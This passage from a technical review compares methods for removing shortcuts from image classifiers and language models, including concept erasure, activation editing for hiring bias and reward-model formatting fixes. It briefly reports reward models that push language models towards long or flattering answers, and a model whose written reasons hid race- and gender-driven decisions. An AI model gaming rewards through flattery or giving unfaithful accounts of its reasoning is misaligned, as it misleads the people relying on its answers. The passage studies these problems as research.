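where D measures how strongly the two pairs depend on each other. One choice for D is distance correlation, which is zero only if the pairs are independent. Another is mutual information, which requires an additional network to estimate it. Müller and Berens also tested an adversarial method that trains the activations to hide the shortcut from a second classifier.

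The behavioural alternative was rebalancing, which repeats examples from the rare groups until the shortcut and the label are no longer linked. Each internal method was tested with and without rebalancing. The table gives the AUC on a test set where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label in 95% of images. The last column shows how often another classifier correctly predicted the patient's sex from z₁, where 50% is guessing.

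| Training method | Digits | X-rays | Retinal scans | Sex read from z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
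| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% |

Müller and Berens conclude that the best approach combines rebalancing with distance correlation. On the retinal scans, the combination improved on rebalancing alone by 0.08, and its results varied much less between runs. On the X-rays, rebalancing alone provided nearly all of the benefit. Adding distance correlation left less information about sex in z₁, but the results differed by only 0.01, well within the variation between runs.

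Distance correlation without rebalancing hardly helped on the X-rays, probably because the penalty conflicts with representing both features correctly. If two balanced labels agree 95% of the time, their correlation is 0.90, so a network that represented both correctly would have strongly dependent z₁ and z₂. Rebalancing removes that conflict. The conflict cannot be the whole explanation, since mutual information worked without rebalancing. However, training with mutual information took 52 minutes on the X-rays, compared with three minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

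Another measure, maximum mean discrepancy, separated the features poorly. When it was combined with rebalancing, a classifier could predict the thickness of the writing from z₁ with 98% accuracy. Müller and Berens suspect that the measure is sensitive to how the activations are distributed. A simpler reason may be that its formula compares the distribution of z₁ with that of z₂, and two identical copies have the same distribution even though they are completely dependent.

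These methods are not clearly mechanism-level either. The penalty acts on activations, but the researchers choose it before training, without inspecting the network. Like Group DRO, it needs a label for the shortcut on every training image, so the benchmark covers only shortcuts that someone has already identified.

### Conditions that favour each approach

Behavioural correction is the better choice when developers know the groups and have enough rare examples, preferably ones that the network has not already fitted. Rebalancing on the X-rays and last-layer retraining on Follicles both meet these conditions. A good pretrained network also reduces the need for more elaborate corrections. On symmetric Camelyon17, Bender and colleagues (2025) found that CFKD beat last-layer retraining by 6.8 points with a network trained from scratch, but by only 1.6 points with a fixed UNI, a large model pretrained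 on tissue images.

Editing a direction inside the network has the clearest advantage when the rare group has few examples, the shortcut is simple and someone can label it. The ClArC methods did not do consistently better on the asymmetric versions, although these should in principle suit the approach especially well. One class there has 200 images with the shortcut and 200 without, which is enough to estimate the direction without using the rare group. RR-ClArC failed on asymmetric Camelyon17. P-ClArC is at least quick to try, since retraining after the projection typically took one or two minutes. CFKD required the most computation of the five methods.

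The choice of correction method matters less when the shortcut is only moderately reliable. On the digits, Müller and Berens found no substantial gain from any method until the shortcut matched the label more than 85% of the time. At 98%, the best methods improved the AUC by 0.25 to 0.30. On the X-rays, some methods helped even when the shortcut matched the label only 70% to 85% of the time.

When the shortcut matches every training label, CFKD is the only one of the five methods that developers can use. It still worked on Squares and Smiling because the generator created the missing combinations and the teacher labelled them. The shortcuts in those datasets, brightness and opacity, are easy cases, since the generator had seen every value of the shortcut and only had to combine it with the other class. In the harder version of Bias in Bios, the generator would have to write biographies of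 female professors and male nurses. A language model trained on general text could probably do that, but the teacher would still have to know that the label should follow the profession.

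## Whether an edit removes the shortcut or only hides it

Most of the comparisons so far used accuracy on shifted data to evaluate corrections. High worst-group accuracy shows that a model did not follow the shortcut on the test examples, which can happen for three reasons. The activations may contain no information about the shortcut, they may contain information that the later layers don't use, or the later layers may still use it but too weakly to change any answer in the test.

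A small example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the core feature c and the shortcut s each take the values +1 and −1, and a corrected classifier predicts the sign of

2c + 0.5s

When the features conflict, the core feature outweighs the shortcut by 1.5, so worst-group accuracy is 100%. If new images have more vivid backgrounds and s grows to ±5, the shortcut outweighs the core feature by 0.5 and the classifier gets every conflicting example wrong. A classifier that gave s a weight of zero would be unaffected by this change. But its activations would still contain s, so refitting the last layer on biased data could restore the old weight. Removing s from the activations would prevent both problems.

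### Linear erasure

Concept erasure edits activations so that a classifier can no longer recover a chosen property from them. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a widely used version, iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Subtract from each activation its component along the classifier's weights.
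3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat until none does better than guessing.

One round is usually not enough, because several directions can each carry part of the information.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that, after an edit, a linear classifier can predict a property no better than a constant can if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the property. The "if" direction has a short proof. A linear classifier's score is b + w·x, so its average score for a class depends only on that class's average activation. The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. If all classes have the same average activation, they also have the same average score, and predicting that score for every input does at least as well as the classifier.

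Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear edit, with a constant shift allowed, that does so while changing the activations least:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − x̄)

Here x̄ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that varies with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

The earlier example with two activations, t + n and n, shows how the methods differ. The best linear classifier for the shortcut t subtracted the second activation from the first. Suppose half of the images have the shortcut and the noise n averages zero.

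| Edit | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | t + n | n |
| INLP, one round | n + t/2 | n + t/2 |
| INLP, two rounds | 0 | 0 |
| Project out the difference between the averages | 0 | n |
| LEACE | n + 1/2 | n |

After one round of INLP, the averages for t = 0 and t = 1 still differ by one half, and the second round erases everything that remains. LEACE estimates t from the difference between the two activations and subtracts it only from the first, since the second doesn't contain t. This leaves the noise n, which could be useful for another task, in both activations.

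The contrast is similar in real models. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from a layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information readable. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that projecting out the difference between the group averages once hides gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbs unrelated words less.

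### What equal averages leave behind

The guarantee covers linear classifiers trained on all the data together. Suppose a layer represents four equally common kinds of people like this:

| Person | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 1 |
| Male nurse | 1 | −1 |
| Female professor | −1 | −1 |
| Male professor | −1 | 1 |

The two activations average (0, 0) for both women and men, so LEACE changes nothing. But their product is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so a nonlinear classifier can recover gender perfectly. A linear classifier can do the same if the data include only nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each class of the task.

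The same paper points out that a score can have the same average in two groups and still help tell them apart. If every man scores 0, while 90% of women score 1 and the other 10% score −9, both groups average 0. But a random woman scores higher than a random man 90% of the time, so the AUC is 0.90.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the *Bias in Bios* biographies by erasing gender from BERT's last layer. Logistic regression then predicted gender no better than chance. The profession classifier's accuracy fell slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how often it recognised women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement, even though no linear classifier could detect gender in the data as a whole. Differences within professions,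 like those in the table, are one possible explanation.

A network's later layers are nonlinear, so they may recover information that an edit at one layer hid from linear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues therefore also applied LEACE at every layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits had changed. Erasing parts of speech this way raised the prediction error of the language model LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. An older erasure method, also applied at every layer, raised the error to 3.24. A researcher who used only the older method would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

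Some methods also try to block nonlinear classifiers. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a small neural network to detect the property, then moves each activation to that network's decision boundary. This protects against the network used in training, but a different one may still detect the property. Belrose and colleagues report that earlier nonlinear edits, fitted against one family of classifiers, gave poor protection against others. They conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

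### Probes that point in the wrong direction

Erasing a shortcut can also remove part of the core feature. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe for a shortcut can rely partly on the core feature, even when the shortcut's own activations are enough for perfect accuracy. This happens because common training methods prefer the boundary with the largest margin (the distance to the nearest example).

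Suppose one activation represents profession and another gender, and the examples lie at these points:

- female nurses at (1, 1) and male professors at (−1, −1);
- female professors at (−1, 3) and male nurses at (1, −3).

The gender activation alone separates women from men with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both activations equally has a margin of 1.41, so training produces that probe instead. INLP then removes the direction (1, 1), which replaces the profession activation with half the difference between profession and gender. Female nurses now have the value 0 and male nurses the value 2. A classifier that used only profession before the edit now scores male and female nurses differently.

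Kumar and colleagues propose a check based on this failure: apply the method to a classifier that does not use the shortcut, which a good method should leave unchanged. INLP failed this check. On MultiNLI, where the shortcut was the presence of negation words, enough rounds of INLP reduced a clean classifier to random guessing whenever the shortcut was correlated with the label. On two collections of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early did not solve the problem. In an artificial text task, by the round when accuracy started to drop, changing the shortcut shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, which was more than it did before the edit.

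Adversarial training, which trains a network to make a probe for the shortcut fail, has a related weakness. If the label and the shortcut agree in 80% of examples, a probe can predict the shortcut with 80% accuracy from the core feature alone. The probe can therefore still work after the shortcut has been removed, and a drop to 80% doesn't prove that it has been. On MultiNLI, adversarial training reduced a classifier's reliance on negation without eliminating it, and it made a classifier that had not relied on negation start to do so.

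LEACE uses no probe, but correlation affects it too. If 90% of the women in the example are nurses and 90% of the men are professors, the average woman is at (0.8, 1.2) and the average man at (−0.8, −1.2). Any linear edit that makes these averages equal removes a mixture of profession and gender. As with P-ClArC, the remedy is to compare women and men within a profession that includes both.

### Restoring a shortcut from frozen features

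Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, look for shortcuts that a corrected classifier could easily use again. Their test, ART, leaves the network unchanged and works on the activations just before the last layer. For each class, it compares the average activations with and without the shortcut, for example waterbirds on water and on land. It partly corrects the difference for any overlap with the direction that separates the classes. If the resulting direction u separates the two groups well enough, ART amplifies it:

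h′ = h + β(u·(h − μ))u

Here h is an image's activations, μ is the average for its class, and β is normally 2, which triples the component along u. The original last layer then classifies h′. In the opening example, this corresponds to making s larger and checking whether the answer changes.

Lu and Ji tested nine versions of the same pretrained image network, each produced by a different method. Five of the methods were ordinary training, training on balanced groups, Group DRO, last-layer retraining and Just Train Twice. The other four (NegGrad+, SCRUB, SalUn and SSD) are unlearning methods, designed to make a model forget particular data or classes. Lu and Ji adapted them to make the shortcut harder to predict from the activations within each class. In SpuCoDogs, the task is to tell small dogs from big ones, and the shortcut is whether the dog is indoors. The table shows worst-group accuracy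 before and after amplification.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8% → 4.5% | 36.7% → 13.9% | 33.4% → 2.0% |
| Training on balanced groups | 50.3% → 47.3% | 80.6% → 77.9% | 77.4% → 75.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 81.3% → 72.1% | 81.7% → 57.2% | 86.0% → 74.6% |
| Group DRO | 64.0% → 55.3% | 82.6% → 58.9% | 85.6% → 74.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 30.3% → 23.2% | 78.5% → 51.7% | 83.0% → 71.6% |
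| NegGrad+ | 38.9% → 10.7% | 81.8% → 46.1% | 70.6% → 34.4% |
| SCRUB | 28.3% → 8.4% | 57.2% → 24.4% | 55.8% → 10.0% |
| SalUn | 20.6% → 7.8% | 82.8% → 53.9% | 68.0% → 23.6% |
| SSD | 36.8% → 16.7% | 81.1% → 33.3% | 64.6% → 43.6% |

On CelebA, six of the corrected networks scored between 80% and 83% before the shortcut was amplified and between 33% and 78% after. Amplifying random directions or directions from shuffled labels had almost no effect, so the drops do not come from disturbing the networks in general. None of the methods deleted the shortcut. Across the seven methods other than ordinary and balanced training, probes could detect the shortcut within each class about as well as after ordinary training, with average accuracies of 84.6% against 85.0% on Waterbirds and 95.2% against 95.1% on SpuCoDogs. The networks differ in how strongly the last layer still responds to it.

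The size of the drops depends on how thoroughly ART corrects for the direction that separates the classes (the class direction), which weakens them as evidence. With the full correction instead of half, the average drop on CelebA shrinks from 32.2 points to 1.9, so some of the original drop may come from disturbing the core feature. The increase in shortcut errors is more specific evidence. These are errors on conflicting images where the classifier gives the answer that the shortcut indicates. On CelebA, ART raised their rate by 17.6 points on average, while amplifying the class direction raised it by only 1.5.

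Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. With two classes, every error on a conflicting image is a shortcut error, so the shortcut error rate cannot exceed 100% minus the worst-group accuracy. For last-layer retraining on Waterbirds after amplification, that limit is 27.9%, but the reported rates add up to 55.4%. The method's apparent resistance on that dataset is therefore uncertain.

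Lu and Ji also tried to repair the NegGrad+ networks by retraining the last layer on both normal and amplified activations. On SpuCoDogs, accuracy after amplification rose from 34.4% to 74.8%. On CelebA it rose from 46.1% to 71.1%, but accuracy on normal activations fell from 81.8% to 50.6%. The repair changes only the last layer, so the shortcut stays in the activations. Even a network that passes ART may contain a shortcut that a nonlinear change could bring back.

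### Removing a cue after it has spread

Where an edit takes place inside the network also matters. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran image classifiers on pairs of images, one with a visual cue such as a background and one without it. At a chosen layer, they took the activations at the cue's location in the first image and replaced them with those from the second. They then measured how much of the cue's effect on the output this undid:

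(original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue)

The result is 1 if the replacement works as well as removing the cue from the image, and 0 if it has no effect. The replacement worked well in early layers. By later layers, information about the cue had spread to other locations, and replacing the activations at the original location barely changed the output. Wang and Lu call the point where this happens lock-in. They found it in 86% to 93% of the pairs, typically between 57% and 66% of the way through the network.

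Their correction, Evidence Reset, acts before lock-in. One small network chooses a layer for each image, and another fills in the activations at the cue's location from the surrounding activations. The table compares its results with those of other methods, averaged over two types of network. The remaining effect is the distance between the corrected prediction and the prediction without the cue, relative to the same distance before correction.

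| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, remaining effect | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 0.64 | 68.9% | 0.70 |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.8% | 0.61 | 66.2% | 0.68 |
| Remove the cue from the image | 85.7% | 0.36 | 63.8% | 0.41 |
| Reset at one fixed layer | 91.4% | 0.27 | 73.9% | 0.30 |
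| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 0.14 | 77.3% | 0.17 |
| Reset at the ideal layer | 94.8% | 0.09 | 79.1% | 0.12 |

Group DRO and last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 14 to 21 points, but the cue kept most of its effect on the predicted probabilities. Choosing the layer for each image improved on a fixed layer by 2.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 points on UrbanCars.

Wang and Lu's experiment shows that a local repair inside the network can work better than an imperfect image edit, and that the repair has to come early. It does not support their conclusion, taken literally, that removing a cue from the image is not equivalent to resetting its accumulated influence. These networks compute every activation afresh from the image, so a cue that is truly absent has no influence left to reset. The reference predictions come from images without the cue, so a perfect image edit would leave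 a remaining effect of zero. The score of 0.36 must therefore come from differences between the edited images and the reference images, such as visible traces of editing.

Evidence Reset also needs more information than the other methods. Someone has to mark the cue in every image, even when the model is in use, and training requires pairs of images with and without the cue. Lock-in concerns the cue's location, so it does not show that late layers are too late for an edit such as P-ClArC, which changes a direction wherever it appears.

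### Fine-tuning on clean data

Another common correction is to continue training the whole network on data without the shortcut. Lubana and colleagues showed that this can leave the old mechanism in place. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, after adding to some of the images a small box whose position revealed the class. They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 images without the box. The table shows accuracy when 60% of the original training images had the box.

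| Method | No box | Box in the usual place | Box in a random place | Usual box, wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

The fine-tuned network's accuracy is 75.7% on clean images but falls to 23.6% when a box appears in a random place, so a developer who tested it only on clean images might think the shortcut was gone. In the last column, the picture belongs to a random class and a prediction counts as correct if it matches the box, so 83.4% means the network mostly follows the box.

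The likely reason is that clean images never show a box paired with the wrong class, so the loss doesn't discourage the model from responding to boxes. This also explains why last-layer retraining did much worse here than on Waterbirds, where the balanced examples used for retraining include birds on the wrong background.

Lubana and colleagues explain the failure through the geometry of the loss. Let θ₀ be the weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ the weights after it, and consider the weights on the straight line between them:

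(1 − t)θ₀ + tθ₁, for t from 0 to 1

After fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate, the loss on images with the box usually stayed low along the whole line between the two networks, and both networks responded the same way to changes in the image. When the loss rose along the line, the networks used different features. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that such a rise, or barrier, always indicates different mechanisms. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate can cross the barrier but tends to damage useful features learned in the original training.

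Their alternative, connectivity-based fine-tuning, creates a barrier on purpose. It adds two terms to the ordinary loss on clean images. One raises the loss on images with the box to a fixed level at random points along the line. The other makes the average activations for each class similar with and without the box. In the table, the resulting network is about equally accurate wherever the box is. The method was less complete on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 42.7% without the box cue, 65.0% with it and 36.4% with a random one. It uses data both with and without the shortcut, so a developer must already know what the shortcut is.

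### Whether edits with sparse autoencoders are stable

SHIFT and similar methods depend on the directions that a sparse autoencoder happens to learn, and these vary with the random numbers used in its training. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether the edits vary too. Li trained five autoencoders with different random seeds on the same layer of an image model and paired each feature in one with the feature in another that pointed in the most similar direction, using every feature only once. Li then ablated the two features separately and compared the changes in the model's output:

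error = Σ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ‖first change‖²

The sums run over the same set of images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, so a second change in the same direction but half the size would pass.

| Image model and layer | Features per autoencoder | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Features that passed with all four other seeds, of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
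| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used autoencoders with random directions, so the agreement is real, but it is far from universal, especially in the middle of the network. Replacing a feature with a weighted combination of features from the other autoencoder hardly helped, raising the number of passes from 1,790 to 1,852 in the last setting. The failures therefore do not come mainly from one autoencoder splitting a feature that the other keeps whole.

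Two features with similar directions can still fail the test, because they can respond to different parts of an image. Comparing what the two features add at the edited layer predicted the result correctly for about 99% of pairs and took a small fraction of the time. Li did not test shortcut removal, which involves ablating many features together. Two autoencoders might divide gender among their features differently and still let someone remove about the same amount of it. But a developer who removes only a few features should repeat the edit with another seed before attributing its effect to the model.

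An autoencoder's directions also depend on its training data, as Lee and colleagues warned, so they may fit new data less well. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, compare the main directions an autoencoder can represent with the directions along which the model's activations are largest on the new data. They call the distance between the two the faithfulness gap, and prove that when the gap is larger, the autoencoder's main directions capture less of the new activations.

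Their remedy needs about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new data. It rotates the autoencoder's directions towards the new activations and then refits them, without changing the rule that decides which features are active. To test it, they removed the 32 most influential features and measured how far the model's score for its prediction fell. A larger drop means that the features listed as important do matter to the output. The table shows the drop before and after realignment. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input.

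| Model and tool | Newer web text | Financial filings | Prompts that induce false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, transcoder | 1.02 → 1.49 | 1.03 → 1.62 | 0.74 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.80 → 0.87 | 0.67 → 0.81 | 1.13 → 1.30 |
| Pythia-1.4B, transcoder | 1.09 → 1.35 | 0.83 → 1.65 | 1.02 → 1.69 |
| Pythia-1.4B, sparse autoencoder | 1.54 → 1.68 | 1.69 → 1.95 | 1.43 → 1.89 |

Realignment helped in every case, but on the larger Llama-3.1-8B it raised the score only from 0.789 to 0.794. The faithfulness gap explains only part of the problem. With the GPT-2 transcoder and the prompts that induce false answers, rotation alone closed the gap completely but lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.44, while refitting alone raised the score to 0.85 even though it left most of the gap.

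Realignment can also change what a feature does. On one prompt where GPT-2 predicted "American", three features favoured other words over nationalities before realignment. Afterwards, the same features were equally active but favoured nationalities. Anyone who had approved or rejected those features by their effect on the output would need to check that judgement again on the new data.

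## Whether internal edits outlast prompts and training in language models

Developers of image classifiers must either edit a network or retrain it, but users of a language model can also tell it in the prompt to ignore a shortcut. An edit is worth its side effects only if it still works on inputs where prompting or fine-tuning (further training on new examples) fails. Researchers have compared edits with prompts in hiring decisions, and with retraining in the models that score answers during training.

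### Anti-bias prompts in realistic hiring tests

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to decide which applicants to interview. They used about 110 real résumés from information technology workers and varied only the names and pronouns on each, to signal a Black or White and a male or female candidate. A difference in interview rates between the groups therefore measures bias. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement about fair hiring.

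In a simple version of the test, these instructions seemed to work, with average race gaps of two points or less in the open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture copied from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, consistently favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. With Meta's company details, three commercial models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had race gaps of 6 to 9 points. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text left gaps of similar size.

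The wording of the task also affected the race gap in ways that would be hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to give brief reasons before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. Comparing decisions on paired résumés can reveal this bias.

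### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks then corrected four open models with affine concept editing, which moves every activation to a neutral position along a direction for race and another for gender. For race, the steps at each layer are:

1. Run the model on invented cases that differ in the person's race, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by the standard deviation σ of that activation: d = (r₊ − r₋) / σ. Then rescale d to length 1 and call it u.
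3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along u: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. When the model is in use, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The same steps give a direction for gender, and the edit subtracts both corrections at every layer and token (a word or piece of a word).

For example, suppose the group averages are (2, 5) and (2, 1) and both activations have the same standard deviation. Then u is (0, 1) and b is 3, so the edit turns both (4, 6) and (4, 0) into (4, 3). P-ClArC uses a formula of the same form, but moves activations to the average of examples without the shortcut. Every candidate has a race and a gender, so no such reference group exists here, and the edit uses the midpoint instead.

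In preliminary tests, using zero as the target position along u severely impaired the Gemma-3 models. In the example, zero lies outside the range between the two groups, so the later layers would receive values they rarely get. Dividing by the standard deviation also helped preserve the Gemma-3 models' abilities. But it can tilt u away from the raw difference between the groups, in which case the edit doesn't make the group averages equal and LEACE's guarantee doesn't apply.

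The table gives the race gap in percentage points, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. A positive number means the model favoured Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Simple test | With Meta's details | With Meta's details, edited | MMLU before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 75.7% → 75.2% |
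| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 73.2% → 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 79.9% → 79.8% |

The edit was tested under distribution shift, since its directions came from short invented cases and the test used real résumés and company texts. With details from General Motors and an instruction to be highly selective, the edit also reduced average race gaps of 2.5 to 5.7 points to less than one point.

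In a further test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, and the other two, Georgetown and Emory, are mostly White. Gemma-3 12B and Mistral both favoured candidates from the Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the edit, they favoured candidates from the mostly White colleges by 2.1 and 1.0 points respectively. Race was probably the main cause of the original gap, because the edit used a direction built from explicit signals of race and removed most of it, though a college can also signal prestige or region. Deleting names, the obvious behavioural correction, would not have helped here.

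Karvonen and Marks summarise the remaining bias as typically under 1% and always below 2.5%, but these figures are averages in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With Gemma-3 12B and Meta's details, the race gaps under the four instructions were 1.4, 1.8, −2.7 and 0.5 points, which average to 0.2. Under one instruction, the same model still favoured women by 5.4 points. An employer would use a single prompt, so the individual figures are more relevant than the average.

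The edit also changed decisions in ways that closing the gap doesn't explain. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates when given Meta's details. Afterwards it accepted about 67% of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but removing a preference alone should have left the common rate near the original two. In the simple test, by contrast, each model's overall acceptance rate moved by at most 1.8 points.

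### An edit that depended on the prompt format

Two months earlier, Nguyen and Tan had less success with a different edit in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025). They asked two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, to judge invented university and job applicants whose names suggested their race. To compute a bias score, they took the standard deviation of the yes-or-no decisions that the same qualifications received across four races, multiplied it by 100, and averaged the results over applicants. The score is 0 if race never changes the decision and 50 if the model always accepts applicants of two races and rejects those of the other two.

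Prompting failed badly in this study. An instruction not to discriminate raised Gemma's bias score for university admissions from 13.5 to 19.6 and lowered its acceptance rate by 25 points. Some other instructions made it reject everyone, which gave it a perfect bias score but made it useless.

To find where Gemma represented race, Nguyen and Tan trained a projection P onto 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions. They took the activation h(t) for one applicant and replaced the part inside this subspace with the part from another applicant s:

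h′ = (h(t) − P·h(t)) + P·h(s)

Training adjusted P until this swap had the same effect on the decision as giving applicant t the name of applicant s. In new admissions cases, the two led to the same decision up to 85% of the time. To remove the bias, Nguyen and Tan then replaced the part inside the subspace with its average over all races. Gemma's bias score fell from 13.5 to 5.8 for admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring. Deleting that part instead lowered the admissions score further, to 2.6, but made the model reject every job applicant.

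They also took the subspace from admissions prompts in ordinary prose and applied it to three other kinds of prompt:

| New setting | Bias score before and after | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.3 → 2.7 | +4 points |
| Admissions, with the profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 → 3.1 | −37 points |
| Admissions, with race stated outright | 22.3 → 4.8 | +21 points |

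Only the transfer to hiring was a clear success. With the bulleted list, the bias score improved because the model's acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole activation lowered the bias score about as much as editing the subspace, so targeting the subspace added little. In LLaMA, the edit reduced bias by 32% for admissions but did not work for hiring, and it transferred even less well.

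Karvonen and Marks knew of these results and used invented data to find their directions, partly to test whether their own edit would transfer better. It did, and several differences could explain why. Karvonen and Marks's models were 4 to 13 times larger. They changed one direction for each attribute, whereas Nguyen and Tan's subspace covered about a quarter of the activation's dimensions and could fit details of one prompt format. Nguyen and Tan also edited only the last token, where the model is about to answer, so their subspace may have contained part of the model's general tendency to say yes or no. The large swings in acceptance rates fit this explanation. Neither study tried both edits on the same model.

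Both studies compared internal edits with prompting, which changes nothing inside the model and needs no new examples. A stronger behavioural comparison would be fine-tuning the model on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, with the same correct decision for both. Karvonen and Marks suggest that targeted training might eventually reduce some of these biases. Their results therefore show that an edit can remain effective where instructions fail, but not that it would work better than such training.

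### Shortcuts in reward models

A reward model gives each answer to a question a score, which then guides the training of a language model. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. The usual loss is

−log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer))

where r is the score and σ converts the difference into a probability. Good answers are often also longer and better formatted, so the reward model can learn to reward those properties directly. The language model may then learn to write long, polished or flattering answers that are no more correct. Researchers measure a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, where guessing yields 50%.

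In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed a reward model's preference for Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown and one without. For each feature of existing sparse autoencoders, they calculated how much more active it was on the Markdown version and how much this difference varied between pairs. They selected the ten features whose difference was largest relative to its variation and set them to zero whenever the reward model ran.

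These autoencoders were built for the base model underlying the reward models, and they fitted the reward models well only in the first ten layers. In later layers, the reconstruction error rose by orders of magnitude. Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, where SteerRM could use the autoencoders, but it could not have corrected a shortcut in the later layers.

The test, RM-Bench, has three levels. The correct answer has better formatting than the wrong answer in Easy pairs, the same formatting in Normal pairs, and worse formatting in Hard pairs. The table shows average accuracy over six reward models.

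| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Subtract the average Markdown difference | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

Some loss on Easy pairs is expected, because the shortcut that was removed pointed to the right answer there. A model that ignored formatting would do about equally well on all three levels. SteerRM narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard from 42 points to 30, so roughly 70% of it remained. Other differences in style, such as length, may account for part of the remaining gap.

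Sun and colleagues conclude from the last row that effective correction requires a sparse autoencoder, but their comparison doesn't establish this. They subtracted the same vector from every answer, with or without Markdown, which left the difference between the two versions unchanged at the layer where they subtracted it. A projection would have removed the difference along the vector's direction. Karvonen and Marks's edit worked without an autoencoder.

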